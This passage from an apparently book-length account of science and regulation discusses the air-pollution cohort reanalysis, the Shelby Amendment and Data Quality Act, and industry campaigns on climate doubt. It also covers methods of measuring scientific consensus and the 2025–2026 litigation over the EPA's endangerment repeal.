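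The paper had flaws, as its critics said, but Needleman was right about lead. The misconduct charge was a poor way to establish either point, because it turned a disagreement about methods into a question about his honesty. It also took up much of his time for years.

### Two studies of dirty air

Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometers across, and many come from burning fuel. Two cohort studies linked them to early death. Douglas Dockery of Harvard and his colleagues published the Six Cities study in 1993, and Arden Pope of Brigham Young University and his colleagues published a larger one in 1995, using American Cancer Society records.

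| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8,111 | 295,223 |
| Cities | 6 | 50 |
| How they joined | Random selection | Volunteers recruited people they knew |
| Follow-up | 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s | About 7 years from 1982 |
| Deaths | 1,430 | 20,765 |
| Fine particles, cleanest to dirtiest city (micrograms per cubic meter) | 11.0 to 29.6 | 9.0 to 33.5 |
| Relative risk of death, dirtiest against cleanest | 1.26 (1.08 to 1.47) | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.26) |
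| Relative risk of death from heart and lung disease | 1.37 (1.11 to 1.68) | 1.31 (1.17 to 1.46) |

The ranges in parentheses are 95 percent confidence intervals. The Cancer Society study also examined sulfate particles, with data on 552,138 adults in 151 cities, and found a relative risk of death of 1.15.

The cities in the two studies covered different ranges of pollution. For each additional 10 micrograms of particles, the death rate was about 13 percent higher in the Six Cities study and 7 percent higher in the Cancer Society study. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could account for the difference.

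Each study was strong where the other was weak. The Harvard researchers had interviewed their subjects and measured the air themselves, but with only six cities, some other difference between places like Steubenville, Ohio, and Portage, Wisconsin, might have explained the result. The Cancer Society study covered many more cities, but the society's volunteers had enrolled friends, relatives and neighbors, who probably did not represent the general population. Its pollution figures came from monitors that the EPA had set up for other purposes.

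Both teams adjusted for smoking, education, body weight and exposure to dust at work, and both acknowledged that unmeasured factors might have affected their results. Critics suggested that the teams had adjusted too little for smoking, secondhand smoke or lack of exercise. They also pointed out that a few years of air measurements might not represent a lifetime of exposure. These objections were reasonable because the relative risks were so small. The E-value for a relative risk of 1.17 is only about 1.6, which means that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole association if it were linked to both pollution and death by risk ratios of about 1.6 each, after the existing adjustments.

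In 1997 the EPA set the first national standards for fine particles, relying partly on the two studies, which provided some of the only data on long-term exposure. Industry expected compliance to cost billions of dollars.

### Why the records were confidential

The researchers held people's medical histories, smoking habits, jobs and causes of death. They had promised confidentiality to participants and made similar promises to the National Death Index, the federal register they used to find out who had died. Deleting the names would not have protected participants' privacy, because in a town the size of Portage, anyone could match an age, a sex and a date of death to an obituary.

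The companies and members of Congress who wanted the data argued that the public had paid for research that would now lead to enormous costs. Industry critics said that peer review was not enough for such an important rule, because reviewers normally judge a manuscript without redoing the analysis. Opponents of release cited the promises made to participants and the researchers' rights to their own work. Both sides had a good case, and publishing or withholding the records outright would have meant ignoring one of them.

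### How the reanalysis worked

In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute, a research organization in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to arrange an independent reanalysis. The American Cancer Society soon did the same. The institute usually gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The project cost $899,046, according to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000).

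The institute's board appointed nine scientists to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the original studies but appointed Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, who had published criticisms of the evidence. An advisory board with members from Mobil, General Motors, the United Auto Workers and the American Lung Association commented on the plans.

Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The oversight panel considered whether applicants had done research to support a position on the particle standard, collaborated closely with the original investigators or helped write the EPA's scientific review. It chose a group from Canadian universities led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access. Krewski's group would keep the records on a secure computer system, then return or destroy them. The original investigators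 would answer questions and could publish comments on the result, but would take no part in the analysis. The institute presented the plan for public comment that April.

Auditors began by comparing the computer files with the original paper or microfilm. For each study they drew a random sample of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates. If 5 percent of the records had contained errors, a sample of that size would almost certainly have revealed some. The auditors found few mistakes in the main variables, but more than 15 percent of the job codes in the Cancer Society data were wrong.

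They found larger mistakes in the computer programs. In the Six Cities study, a programming error had cut short the follow-up of some participants, mostly in two of the cleaner cities, and lost about 1 percent of the observation time. In the Cancer Society study, errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. The society had also noticed these errors. Correcting the errors slightly strengthened the results. Among women who had ever smoked, the relative risk of death from heart and lung disease rose from 1.27 (0.92 to 1.74) to 1.32 (1.01 to 1.72), which made the result statistically significant.

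The air measurements were harder to audit. Harvard's original particle database no longer existed, so the auditors had to use a reconstructed file. They found that the researchers had rejected readings under different rules in different years. No raw pollution records were available for the Cancer Society study, so Krewski's team built a new set from EPA databases.

The team then repeated the original calculations and tried many alternatives.

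| Analysis | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 1.26 (1.08 to 1.47) | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.26) |
| Same method, errors corrected | 1.28 (1.10 to 1.48) | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) |
| No adjustment for smoking or other personal habits | 1.33 (1.14 to 1.54) | 1.27 (1.18 to 1.37) |
| Adjustment for many more personal factors | 1.27 (1.09 to 1.49) | 1.17 (1.09 to 1.26) |
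| Particle levels that change over time | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) | |
| New pollution data for the same 50 cities | | 1.14 (1.06 to 1.22) |
| Adjustment for each city's population change | | 1.07 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Adjustment for sulfur dioxide | | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.13) |

All the figures are relative risks of death from any cause. The fourth row is the best evidence against the critics who blamed smoking or other habits. Adjusting for the original list of personal factors had reduced the Cancer Society figure substantially, but adding many more hardly changed it. Those factors could hide a large error only if the team had measured them very badly.

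### Education and sulfur dioxide

The team also found that air pollution seemed to do more harm to people with less schooling. In the Cancer Society study, the relative risk was 1.35 (1.17 to 1.56) for people who had not finished high school and 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) for those who had studied beyond it. Nobody knew why, but poorer health, diet or medical care might make less educated people more vulnerable. Only 11 percent of the Cancer Society's participants had not finished high school, compared with 28 percent in the Six Cities study. This difference may partly explain why the Six Cities study found a larger effect, and it suggests that the Cancer Society figure could be too low for the country as a whole.

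The findings on sulfur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, were more awkward for the EPA. Sulfur dioxide by itself had a relative risk of 1.30 (1.23 to 1.38). When the team included it in the Cancer Society analysis, the excess risk from fine particles almost disappeared. With a method that allowed for differences between cities, the relative risk for particles was 1.14 (0.98 to 1.32), which was still not significant. For heart and lung disease, the link with particles remained with both methods.

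The institute concluded that the reanalysis had not substantively altered the original finding of an association. That is fair, but the EPA was regulating fine particles, and the new results left more doubt about whether particles were responsible. This kind of study cannot easily remove that doubt, because pollutants from the same chimneys rise and fall together. Krewski's team suggested that more than one part of the mixture might be responsible, and the institute's reviewers agreed. A later follow-up of the Harvard cohort, *Reduction in Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*, linked falling particle levels to a falling risk of death. This makes a permanent difference between the cities a less likely explanation, though sulfur dioxide could have fallen too.

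The sulfur dioxide and population figures came from public sources. The team needed the confidential records to calculate an adjusted death rate for each city, but could then test city-wide explanations without using individual data. Publishing the city rates would have let outsiders do much of the same work with little risk to privacy.

### Who accepted it

Both sides had agreed to the process before anyone knew the result. Harvard and the Cancer Society had handed over their data, known critics helped choose the analysts, and industry representatives had a chance to propose tests. This made it hard for either side to claim that the other had rigged the analysis. The agreement did not guarantee that either side would accept the result, but the original investigators evidently respected the work. By 2002 Krewski and his colleague Richard Burnett had coauthored a longer follow-up of the Cancer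 Society cohort with Pope.

The US Chamber of Commerce still wanted access to the Harvard data. Its position had some basis, since anyone outside the project had to trust the institute. Even a good second review could not meet the Chamber's demand for the records. The same demand appeared in later bills, rules and orders on the evidence that agencies may use.

The reanalysis also did not delay the standard. Checking the evidence delays protection only if the regulator has to wait for the result, and the EPA had adopted the standard in 1997, three years before Krewski's team finished. The institute timed the project to inform the agency's next review.

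### The Shelby Amendment

In 1980 the Supreme Court had ruled in *Forsham v. Harris* that a group of physicians could not use the Freedom of Information Act to get data from a federally funded diabetes study, because the researchers held the data and the law covered only records held by the government. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama, angry about the Harvard dispute, added two sentences to a huge spending bill to change this. They required the Office of Management and Budget to make "all data produced under an award" available through the act.

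Taken literally, this would have included unfinished work and laboratory notes. The budget office received more than 9,000 comments on its first draft and revised it twice. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective* describes how the final version of 1999 narrowed the law:

- **Use.** It covered only published or officially cited findings that an agency had used in an action with the force of law.
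- **Material.** It covered the facts that scientists would need to validate a finding, but not drafts, research plans, peer reviews or letters to colleagues.
- **Privacy.** It exempted trade secrets and information that could identify a participant.
- **Date.** It applied only to new and renewed grants.

The Chamber of Commerce said the budget office had gone too far and planned to sue. Public Citizen, a consumer group often opposed to business, also objected to the limit on older grants, so support for wider access did not come only from companies. Researchers had feared harassment, but few requests arrived at first. By the time of a National Academies workshop on the law, the NIH had received seven and granted four.

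### What Philip Morris wanted

The Harvard dispute was the immediate cause of the amendment, but cigarette makers had been seeking such a law for their own reasons. *Legislating "Sound Science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) uses internal tobacco documents to trace a campaign that Philip Morris began in the late 1990s, while it was disputing the link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The company wanted laws that would let it obtain confidential research data and reanalyze them by industry-written standards. It formed coalitions with other companies, sponsored symposia on "research integrity" and drafted language for the laws.

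The Data Quality Act of 2000 requires federal agencies to meet quality standards for the information they disseminate. Companies can use it to challenge the evidence behind existing or proposed rules.

| | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shelby Amendment, as narrowed | Data from federally funded research at universities, hospitals and other nonprofits, if an agency used the published findings in a binding action | Private research, even when an agency relies on it, and federally funded research by for-profit companies |
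| Data Quality Act | Information that federal agencies disseminate | Research that companies publish or promote themselves |

UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005), a press release on work by Baba and colleagues, says the Data Quality Act applies only to government-sponsored research. This is slightly overstated. The law applies based on who disseminates the information, so it could cover a company's study if an agency adopted and published the results. The release is right about the larger imbalance. A drug company could use these laws to question a federal study, but a public health group could not use them to question research the company had published itself.

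Baba and colleagues conclude only that the tobacco industry "played a role" in the laws. This caution is sensible, because many other industries wanted the laws and Congress might have acted without Philip Morris. *The Science for Profit Model*, a 2021 account of corporate influence on science, treats changing the rules for using evidence as a separate strategy from disputing particular findings. A company that expects many unwelcome studies gains more from a law that makes all of them easier to attack than from a good critique of one.

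### The case for checkable data

The laws could have been a good idea whatever Philip Morris's motives were. Supporters argued that if a rule costs people billions of dollars, they should be able to check the evidence for it, especially when taxpayers have paid for the research. Even opponents of the Shelby Amendment accepted the principle. The air pollution reanalysis also gives it some support, because the auditors found programming errors that peer reviewers had missed, and the team's new models raised a real question about sulfur dioxide.

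But the auditors found those errors without releasing anyone's records. *Science Advocacy and Scientific Due Process*, a lawyer's article in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed replacing the Shelby Amendment with similar reanalyses, reserved for disputed studies behind costly regulations. Someone would have to decide which studies qualified, and whoever requested a reanalysis would normally pay for it. The proposal would protect privacy better than public release and discourage requests meant only to burden researchers. Its main weakness is that it works best when researchers cooperate, which Harvard did but Needleman at first refused to do.

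The exemption for private research is much harder to defend by the supporters' own reasoning. The legal explanation is that the amendment worked through the rules for federal grants, which do not bind companies that pay for their own studies. But a regulation can rest on a manufacturer's data as easily as on a university's, and people exposed to a product's risks have as much reason to check the evidence as companies that must pay to comply with a rule.

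## Climate change, measured consensus and dissent, 1988 to 2026

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that human emissions were already warming the planet. Later that year two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review climate research for governments. Honest doubt was still possible in 1990, when the panel said in its first report that it did not expect an unequivocal detection of the human effect for at least a decade. It first found "a discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, and by 2021 it called the human influence on warming unequivocal.

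### The campaign in its own papers

Oil, coal and car companies and their trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose limits on emissions. In the early 1990s the coalition told lawmakers and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases in climate change was "not well understood." Its own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied." They also thought it was still impossible to predict accurately how much the climate would change, so their view was closer to the coalition's public claim than the quotations suggest. It is more damaging that the coalition, before circulating the draft, cut the part in which the advisers examined the main theories of climate skeptics and found them unconvincing.

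In April 1998, four months after governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a communications plan. The team included people from Exxon, Chevron and the electric utility Southern Company, as well as Steve Milloy of the sound science coalition that Philip Morris had helped create. The team wrote that it would achieve "victory" when average citizens recognized uncertainties in climate science and this recognition had become "conventional wisdom." Its measures of victory were about what people believed and did not include finding out how much the planet would warm. The team also proposed recruiting and training five scientists who were new to the public debate. Because the plan was a draft, it is better evidence of what the team wanted than of what anyone later did.

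The political consultant Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice in a 2002 memo. He warned that the scientific debate was "closing" against them but was "not yet closed," and urged them to keep the lack of certainty central to their argument. He reasoned that voters would change their views on policy if they came to think the science was settled. The memo was unusually candid about closure, because Luntz could see that scientists were reaching agreement and wanted politicians to act before the public noticed. In 2019, he told senators that he had been wrong about climate change.

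### What Exxon's scientists projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the company's private science by comparing its projections of global temperature with measurements up to 2019. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications and found 16 projections, dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind twelve of them, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

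A projection counted as accurate if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 16 projections, or 63 percent, were accurate. Of the six that were not, four had projected too little warming. Some projections came from the same graph and differed only in their assumed emissions. Counting each graph or table once gives ten out of 12, or 83 percent. After adjustment for the difference between assumed and actual emissions, 75 percent were accurate by either count.

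This test is easy on vague projections, because a wide range of uncertainty makes it more likely that the interval will include zero. Both of the graphs that failed the simpler comparison were among the only three without uncertainty bars. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's typical error with the error of assuming no warming at all:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of assuming no change).

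If temperatures rise steadily by 0.20°C a decade and a model projected 0.25°C, the model's skill is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75 percent. A model that projected twice the actual warming would score zero. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, and the company's own models averaged 72 percent. Hansen's 1988 projections scored between 38 and 66 percent. The earliest Exxon projection, from 1977, was much too warm and scored only 22 percent.

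On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, which matched academic and government models within the margin of error. This agreement is more useful evidence than the scores, which do not prove that executives knew the future, because nobody in 1982 could have known that a particular projection would turn out well. Yet in 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody had "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions." Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, so the company had not hidden all of its research, and Raymond was contradicting work that his own scientists had published.

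Supran and Oreskes have given expert advice to plaintiffs suing oil companies, which is a reason to be careful with their account of the company's motives. It matters much less for the comparison, which anyone can repeat from the graphs and the temperature record.

### Counting papers

Luntz's advice depended on voters believing that scientists disagreed. Three well-known studies have tested that belief by counting published papers.

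| | Oreskes (2004) | Cook and colleagues (2013) | Lynas and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | 1993 to 2003 | 1991 to 2011 | 2012 to 2020 |
| Papers examined | 928 | 11,944 | 3,000, sampled from 88,125 |
| Took no position on the cause | 25% | 66% | Most |
| Rejected human-caused warming | 0 | 78 | 4 |
| Reported agreement | No paper disagreed | 97% of papers with a position | More than 99% |

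The historian Naomi Oreskes read 928 abstracts from a database search for "global climate change", sorted them by position, and found none that dissented. The social anthropologist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 dissenting papers in a similar search, but later withdrew nearly all of them. Even without his examples, Oreskes's result is compatible with a true dissenting share of up to about 0.3 percent, so it showed that dissent was very rare in the journals, not that there was none.

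John Cook and his colleagues had two volunteers rate each abstract. The volunteers came from Cook's website, Skeptical Science, which rebuts climate skeptics, and they initially disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings. To check for bias, Cook's team asked the papers' authors to rate their own papers. Only 14 percent of the authors it contacted replied, but 97 percent of their papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, the same share as in the volunteers' ratings.

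The economist Richard Tol argued that correcting for the volunteers' errors would lower the figure to about 91 percent. Cook's team replied that his correction implied the existence of about 300 papers rejecting human-caused warming, and that nobody could find them. Tol did not doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supported a human cause.

A better criticism is that the 97 percent combines different claims. Most of the endorsements were implicit, for instance in a paper on how to reduce emissions. Only 73 abstracts explicitly put the human share of warming above or below half, and 64 of them (88 percent) put it above. Critics who divide the 64 by all 11,944 abstracts get half a percent, but that treats papers that did not discuss the cause of warming, such as those on crops or sea ice, as refusals to endorse human causation.

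For their highest figures, Mark Lynas and his colleagues instead counted papers that stated no position as agreeing, arguing that scientists seldom restate what everyone in their field accepts. The argument is reasonable, since papers on earthquakes rarely defend plate tectonics, but a paper might also state no position because the question was irrelevant to it. Excluding these papers lowers the team's result only slightly, to about 99.5 percent.

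All three counts are good evidence that climate scientists were not split, but weaker evidence that they were right. A biologist who opens a paper on butterflies by mentioning human-caused warming has accepted the conclusion without testing it, and hundreds of such papers may rely on the same few studies of what causes the warming.

### Mapping who cites whom

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wanted to measure scientific consensus without anyone having to judge what papers meant. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, they treated each paper as a point in a network and each citation as a link. Papers that mostly cite one another form a community. They reasoned that these communities should be sharply separated when a field is divided into rival camps, and that the divisions should fade as consensus forms.

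Modularity measures how sharply the communities stand out. For each community, take the share of all links that fall inside it and subtract the share that would fall inside it by chance, then add up the results:

*Q* = Σ [ *L* / *m* − (*d* / 2*m*)² ].

Here *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number inside one community, and *d* is the number of link ends attached to that community's papers. Suppose two equally active camps produce 100 citations. By chance, about half would stay within a camp. If 90 do, modularity is 0.90 − 0.50, or 0.40. If only 50 do, modularity is zero, and the network shows no sign of two camps.

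Shwed and Bearman tried the method on questions that scientists now regard as settled. In research on smoking and cancer, and on coffee and cancer, the divisions lost importance as consensus formed. Smoking research kept returning to the same questions in the 1950s, when statisticians were still arguing about selection and genes. Consensus formed in both cases, but on opposite answers, since smoking causes cancer and coffee apparently does not. Modularity can therefore indicate that scientists agree, but learning what they agree on requires reading the papers. Official verdicts can lag behind. The International Agency for Research on Cancer listed coffee as a possible cause of bladder cancer until 2016, six years after Shwed and Bearman treated the question as closed.

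Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected that scientists also cite papers to attack them. In the example above, two camps that used half their citations to criticize each other would have a modularity of zero, the same as a field in complete agreement. The three researchers proposed separating positive citations from negative ones.

Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the method, and that sorting citations would bring back the expert judgment the method was meant to avoid. This worry is sensible where money is at stake, because a company's experts and a regulator's would probably sort the citations differently. But Shwed and Bearman also relied on such judgment when they described research on vaccines and autism as responding to "irrelevant external critiques," because the shape of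 a network cannot show that a critique is irrelevant.

The objection is strongest for a dispute in which a few opponents constantly answer each other, and weaker for a large field in which most citations acknowledge earlier work. For climate change, Shwed and Bearman found a pattern in which each answer quickly led to new questions. Their result agrees with the paper counts, and because the two methods have different weaknesses, this agreement is stronger evidence than a fourth count would be.

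### When agreement is evidence

People can agree for bad reasons, such as copying one another, sharing an employer or fearing for their careers. In 2013 the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation for a consensus. The scientists must mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence. Their conclusion must appear to rest on several independent kinds of evidence. The people who agree must also be socially diverse, so that no common interest or prejudice could easily explain their agreement.

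The old view that ordinary levels of lead in the body were natural and harmless would have failed the second and third conditions, because it relied heavily on one laboratory, which the lead industry paid for. The conclusion that people are warming the planet meets those conditions much better. Thermometers, satellites and ocean measurements all show warming, and the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere warmed, which a brighter sun would not cause. The people who agreed were also diverse, and included scientists at Exxon, which stood to lose from the conclusion. This may be the most important implication of Supran and colleagues' results, apart from the question of who deceived whom.

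Miller's first condition is harder to satisfy in public argument, where "the consensus" may mean agreement that people cause some of the warming, that they cause most of it, or that it will be very harmful. Evidence of agreement on the first claim is not necessarily evidence of agreement on the third.

Peter Vickers, another philosopher, argues in his 2022 book *Identifying Future-Proof Science* that a claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would call it an established fact and their community is large, international and diverse. American geologists' rejection of continental drift would not have qualified, because geologists elsewhere took the idea more seriously.

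Whether a claim meets Vickers's 95 percent threshold depends on which scientists are counted as relevant. In a 2021 survey of Earth scientists by Krista Myers and colleagues, about 91 percent of all respondents said that people were causing most of the warming, which is below the threshold. Among the climate researchers who had published most, everyone said so. The narrower group is the better one to ask about causes, but an opponent can object that specialists have a stake in their own field. Counting papers does not settle whether a claim meets the threshold, because Vickers's test concerns what scientists would assert, and most papers assert nothing on the question.

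The two tests work best together, because a percentage shows only how many scientists agree, and Miller's conditions help determine whether that agreement should persuade others.

### Harmful dissent

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent from the climate consensus harms science itself. Climate scientists have had to spend time answering the same bad objections, and some have avoided certain topics or softened their conclusions for fear of attack. Herbert Needleman lost years of work on lead in a similar way.

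Biddle and Leuschner used the argument from inductive risk to distinguish this kind of dissent from the useful kind. They proposed that dissent is harmful if four conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences; the dissenting research violates established standards; it reduces producers' risk of paying for needless regulation by increasing the risk to the public; and the producers and the public are largely different people. Brush Wellman's defense of the old beryllium limit probably meets all four, because its managers could explain away every sick worker, and the workers bore the risk.

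Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, doubt that anyone can apply such criteria reliably. Scientists often disagree about which standards a study should meet. When the EPA switched to a 90 percent confidence interval for secondhand smoke, its critics said it had broken an established standard. The line between producers and the public can also be unclear, since coal miners and people with high fuel bills have interests on both sides. Officials or journals that use the criteria may silence a critic who is right. In their 2018 book *The Fight Against Doubt*, de Melo-Martín and Intemann recommend building better-trusted institutions and arguing openly about values instead of trying to identify bad dissenters.

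They are right that a label is a poor basis for excluding anyone. But the harm that Biddle and Leuschner describe remains, and scientists need some way to decide when they have answered an objection often enough. They can stop answering it without preventing anyone from publishing it.

In Schachtman Law's *Manufacturing Consent*, the defense lawyer Nathan Schachtman complains that David Michaels and others use the phrase "manufacturing doubt" to silence critics. He makes two main objections. Opponents call scientists with industry ties corrupt for criticizing a finding, but treat their acceptance of a finding as a reluctant admission. The accusation also assumes that the disputed conclusion is true, which is what the critics are questioning. He cites in support de Melo-Martín and Intemann and the sociologist Robert Merton, who listed "organized skepticism" among the norms of science.

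The first objection is weak. People have less reason to invent statements that hurt their own interests, so it is rational to give such statements more weight, as courts do. The second is much stronger. Someone who calls a criticism manufactured has not yet answered it, and in the beryllium case Michaels attacked a reanalysis without mentioning that the original researchers had found the same weakness. Schachtman overreaches when he treats the phrase as merely a way to suppress dissent, because the tobacco companies described doubt as their product in their own memos. Merton's list of norms also included disinterestedness, which paid doubt violates.

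### Five scientists and a critical review

In early 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright brought together five well-known critics of mainstream climate science as the Climate Working Group: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Their task was to write what the Department of Energy called "a critical assessment of the conventional narrative on climate change." The department published the report that July as *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*.

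The five did not deny that carbon dioxide warms the planet. They argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that American records show no long-term increase in most kinds of extreme weather, and that warming may do less economic damage than people commonly believe. They also wrote that American policies would have undetectably small direct effects on the global climate. The 97 percent figure is weak evidence against these claims, because Cook's volunteers rated what papers said about the causes of warming.

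More than 85 other scientists, organized by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied on the substance with a review of over 400 pages that accused the group of using evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. In September 2025 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute." There is still real disagreement about how much economic damage to expect, and neither Vickers's threshold nor Miller's conditions would support treating one estimate as settled. But regulators do not need a precise estimate of the damage to decide that a pollutant is dangerous.

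Biddle and Leuschner's conditions give a mixed answer. A mistaken rejection of climate risks would be harmful, and much of the harm would fall on people who do not own power plants or oil fields. But the two sides disagreed about whether the five broke scientific standards, so the conditions cannot settle the argument without a detailed check of the report. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's approach leads more directly to the question of whether the government obtained its advice fairly, which outsiders can answer.

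The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued over that question in August 2025. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the government to hold open meetings, keep open records and have a fair balance of views. In September, Judge William Young of the federal district court in Massachusetts rejected the department's argument that its group was exempt, but declined to issue a preliminary injunction. In December he ordered the department to release the group's records. On January 30, 2026, he ruled that the department had violated the requirements on meetings, records and balance, according to a timeline by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

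Young did not rule on whether the five were right about the climate. Cameron Kovach, writing for The Wildlife Society, interpreted the ruling to mean that agencies could no longer use the report as a technical basis for decisions. The ruling did not withdraw the report, however, and the department kept it on its website. A spokesperson responded that the group had merely pointed out that climate science was "far from settled."

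Wright chose only known skeptics of the consensus, whereas the Surgeon General had let the tobacco industry veto members of the 1964 smoking committee. Nobody outside the department learned of Wright's group until the EPA used its work. Asking skeptics to criticize a consensus is not improper, and a good critique might improve it, but even a reader with no opinion on climate models could expect a panel chosen this way to reach the conclusion it reached.

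### From uncertain science to settled law

The EPA used the report to attack the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. In 2007, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the agency could not refuse to judge their danger for reasons unrelated to the science. The finding became the basis for limits on vehicle emissions, and the agency relied on similar findings for power plants and oil and gas operations.

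On August 1, 2025, the EPA proposed to repeal its endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It announced the final repeal on February 12, 2026, and published it six days later. In the final version, the EPA dropped one of the proposal's original grounds, according to Harvard EELP's summaries.

| Ground for repeal | Proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| The Clean Air Act covers only pollution with direct local or regional effects | Yes | Yes |
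| New American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone | Yes | Yes |
| Regulating them is costly and futile | Yes | Yes |
| Climate science is too uncertain to support the finding | Yes | No |

Dropping the scientific argument protected the repeal from some of the trouble over the Working Group, and also made the agency's case more ambitious. If an administration repeals a rule because the science is uncertain, a later one can restore it as the evidence improves. But if the courts agree that the agency has no authority over greenhouse gases, later administrations could not regulate them under the Act unless Congress changed the law.

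Brasher and Malone (2026) explain in *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation* that the EPA also considers the link between vehicle emissions and public health too attenuated to justify regulation. Its argument that regulation would be futile depends on climate modeling. According to Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, the agency concluded that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have only a trivial effect on global temperature.

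A rough calculation supports the arithmetic. The IPCC's best estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. American road vehicles emit about 1.5 billion tonnes a year, which would total 0.11 trillion tonnes over 75 years and raise temperatures by about 0.05°C. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any source of emissions. Thirty sources of that size would together cause 1.5°C of warming, yet a regulator who considered each one separately would never act. In its 2007 decision, the Supreme Court said that agencies do not usually solve enormous problems at once, and that American vehicles made a meaningful contribution by any standard.

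The futility argument also works only if scientists can calculate how much a given quantity of emissions warms the planet. In its proposal, the agency had argued both that the science was too uncertain to show danger and that vehicle rules would reliably have a negligible effect. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but the two positions are hard to reconcile as a view of the evidence.

Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission*, call the repeal "largely unwanted by industry," so it would be too simple to describe it as the success of the oil industry's old campaign. One reason for companies to be wary is that they may lose a protection against lawsuits if the EPA has no authority over greenhouse gases. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court held that this authority blocked certain suits against polluters under federal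 common law.

### The cases still open

Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington on the day the EPA published it. Other challenges followed, including a joint one on March 19 from 25 states and territories (Massachusetts among them), Washington, D.C., and a dozen local governments, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The repeal took effect on April 20.

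Much of the dispute so far has been about procedure. The challengers say that the EPA replaced the Working Group's report with a new analysis of futility after public comment had closed, so nobody outside the agency could check its methods. Four petitions in April asked the agency to reconsider for that reason, and environmental and health groups sued over the repeal process in June, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*. In a July 29 motion, which Menton (2026) quotes in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, most of the challengers asked the court to pause the case for 30 days and wrote that the agency had only "purported to eschew reliance" on the report.

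Francis Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, accuses the challengers of stalling until a new president can reverse it. His *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) cites an April 22 order that postponed written arguments on the merits until the court had dealt with preliminary motions. His suspicion is plausible, since a decision after January 2029 could come under a different administration. But delay also hurts the challengers, because the standards they are suing to restore are not in force while the case continues. One group of young plaintiffs asked the court in May to suspend the repeal in the meantime, and the other challengers took no position.

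Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the case was still pending on November 19, 2026. Separate suits challenge the partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants. If the judges accept the EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, they can uphold the vehicle repeal without ruling on climate science.

The companies' past statements are at issue in another case. On October 5, 2026, the Supreme Court heard arguments in *Suncor Energy v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*, in which two Colorado governments seek compensation from Suncor and ExxonMobil for climate damage. The companies argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, bars the claims, even those based on alleged deception. The justices are also considering whether they can hear the appeal at this stage. If the suit goes ahead, the Colorado courts would still have to decide whether anyone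 was deceived and what damage followed.

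## What sponsorship does to published results, 1998 to 2026

Exxon's scientists projected about as much warming as academics did, so research a company pays for can be sound. To find out how sponsorship usually affects results, researchers collect many studies of one question and sort them by who paid. The funding effect is the association between who pays for a study and what it concludes. It may arise because sponsors influence the work, hire people who already agree with them, or pay for different experiments.

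### Reviews of passive smoking

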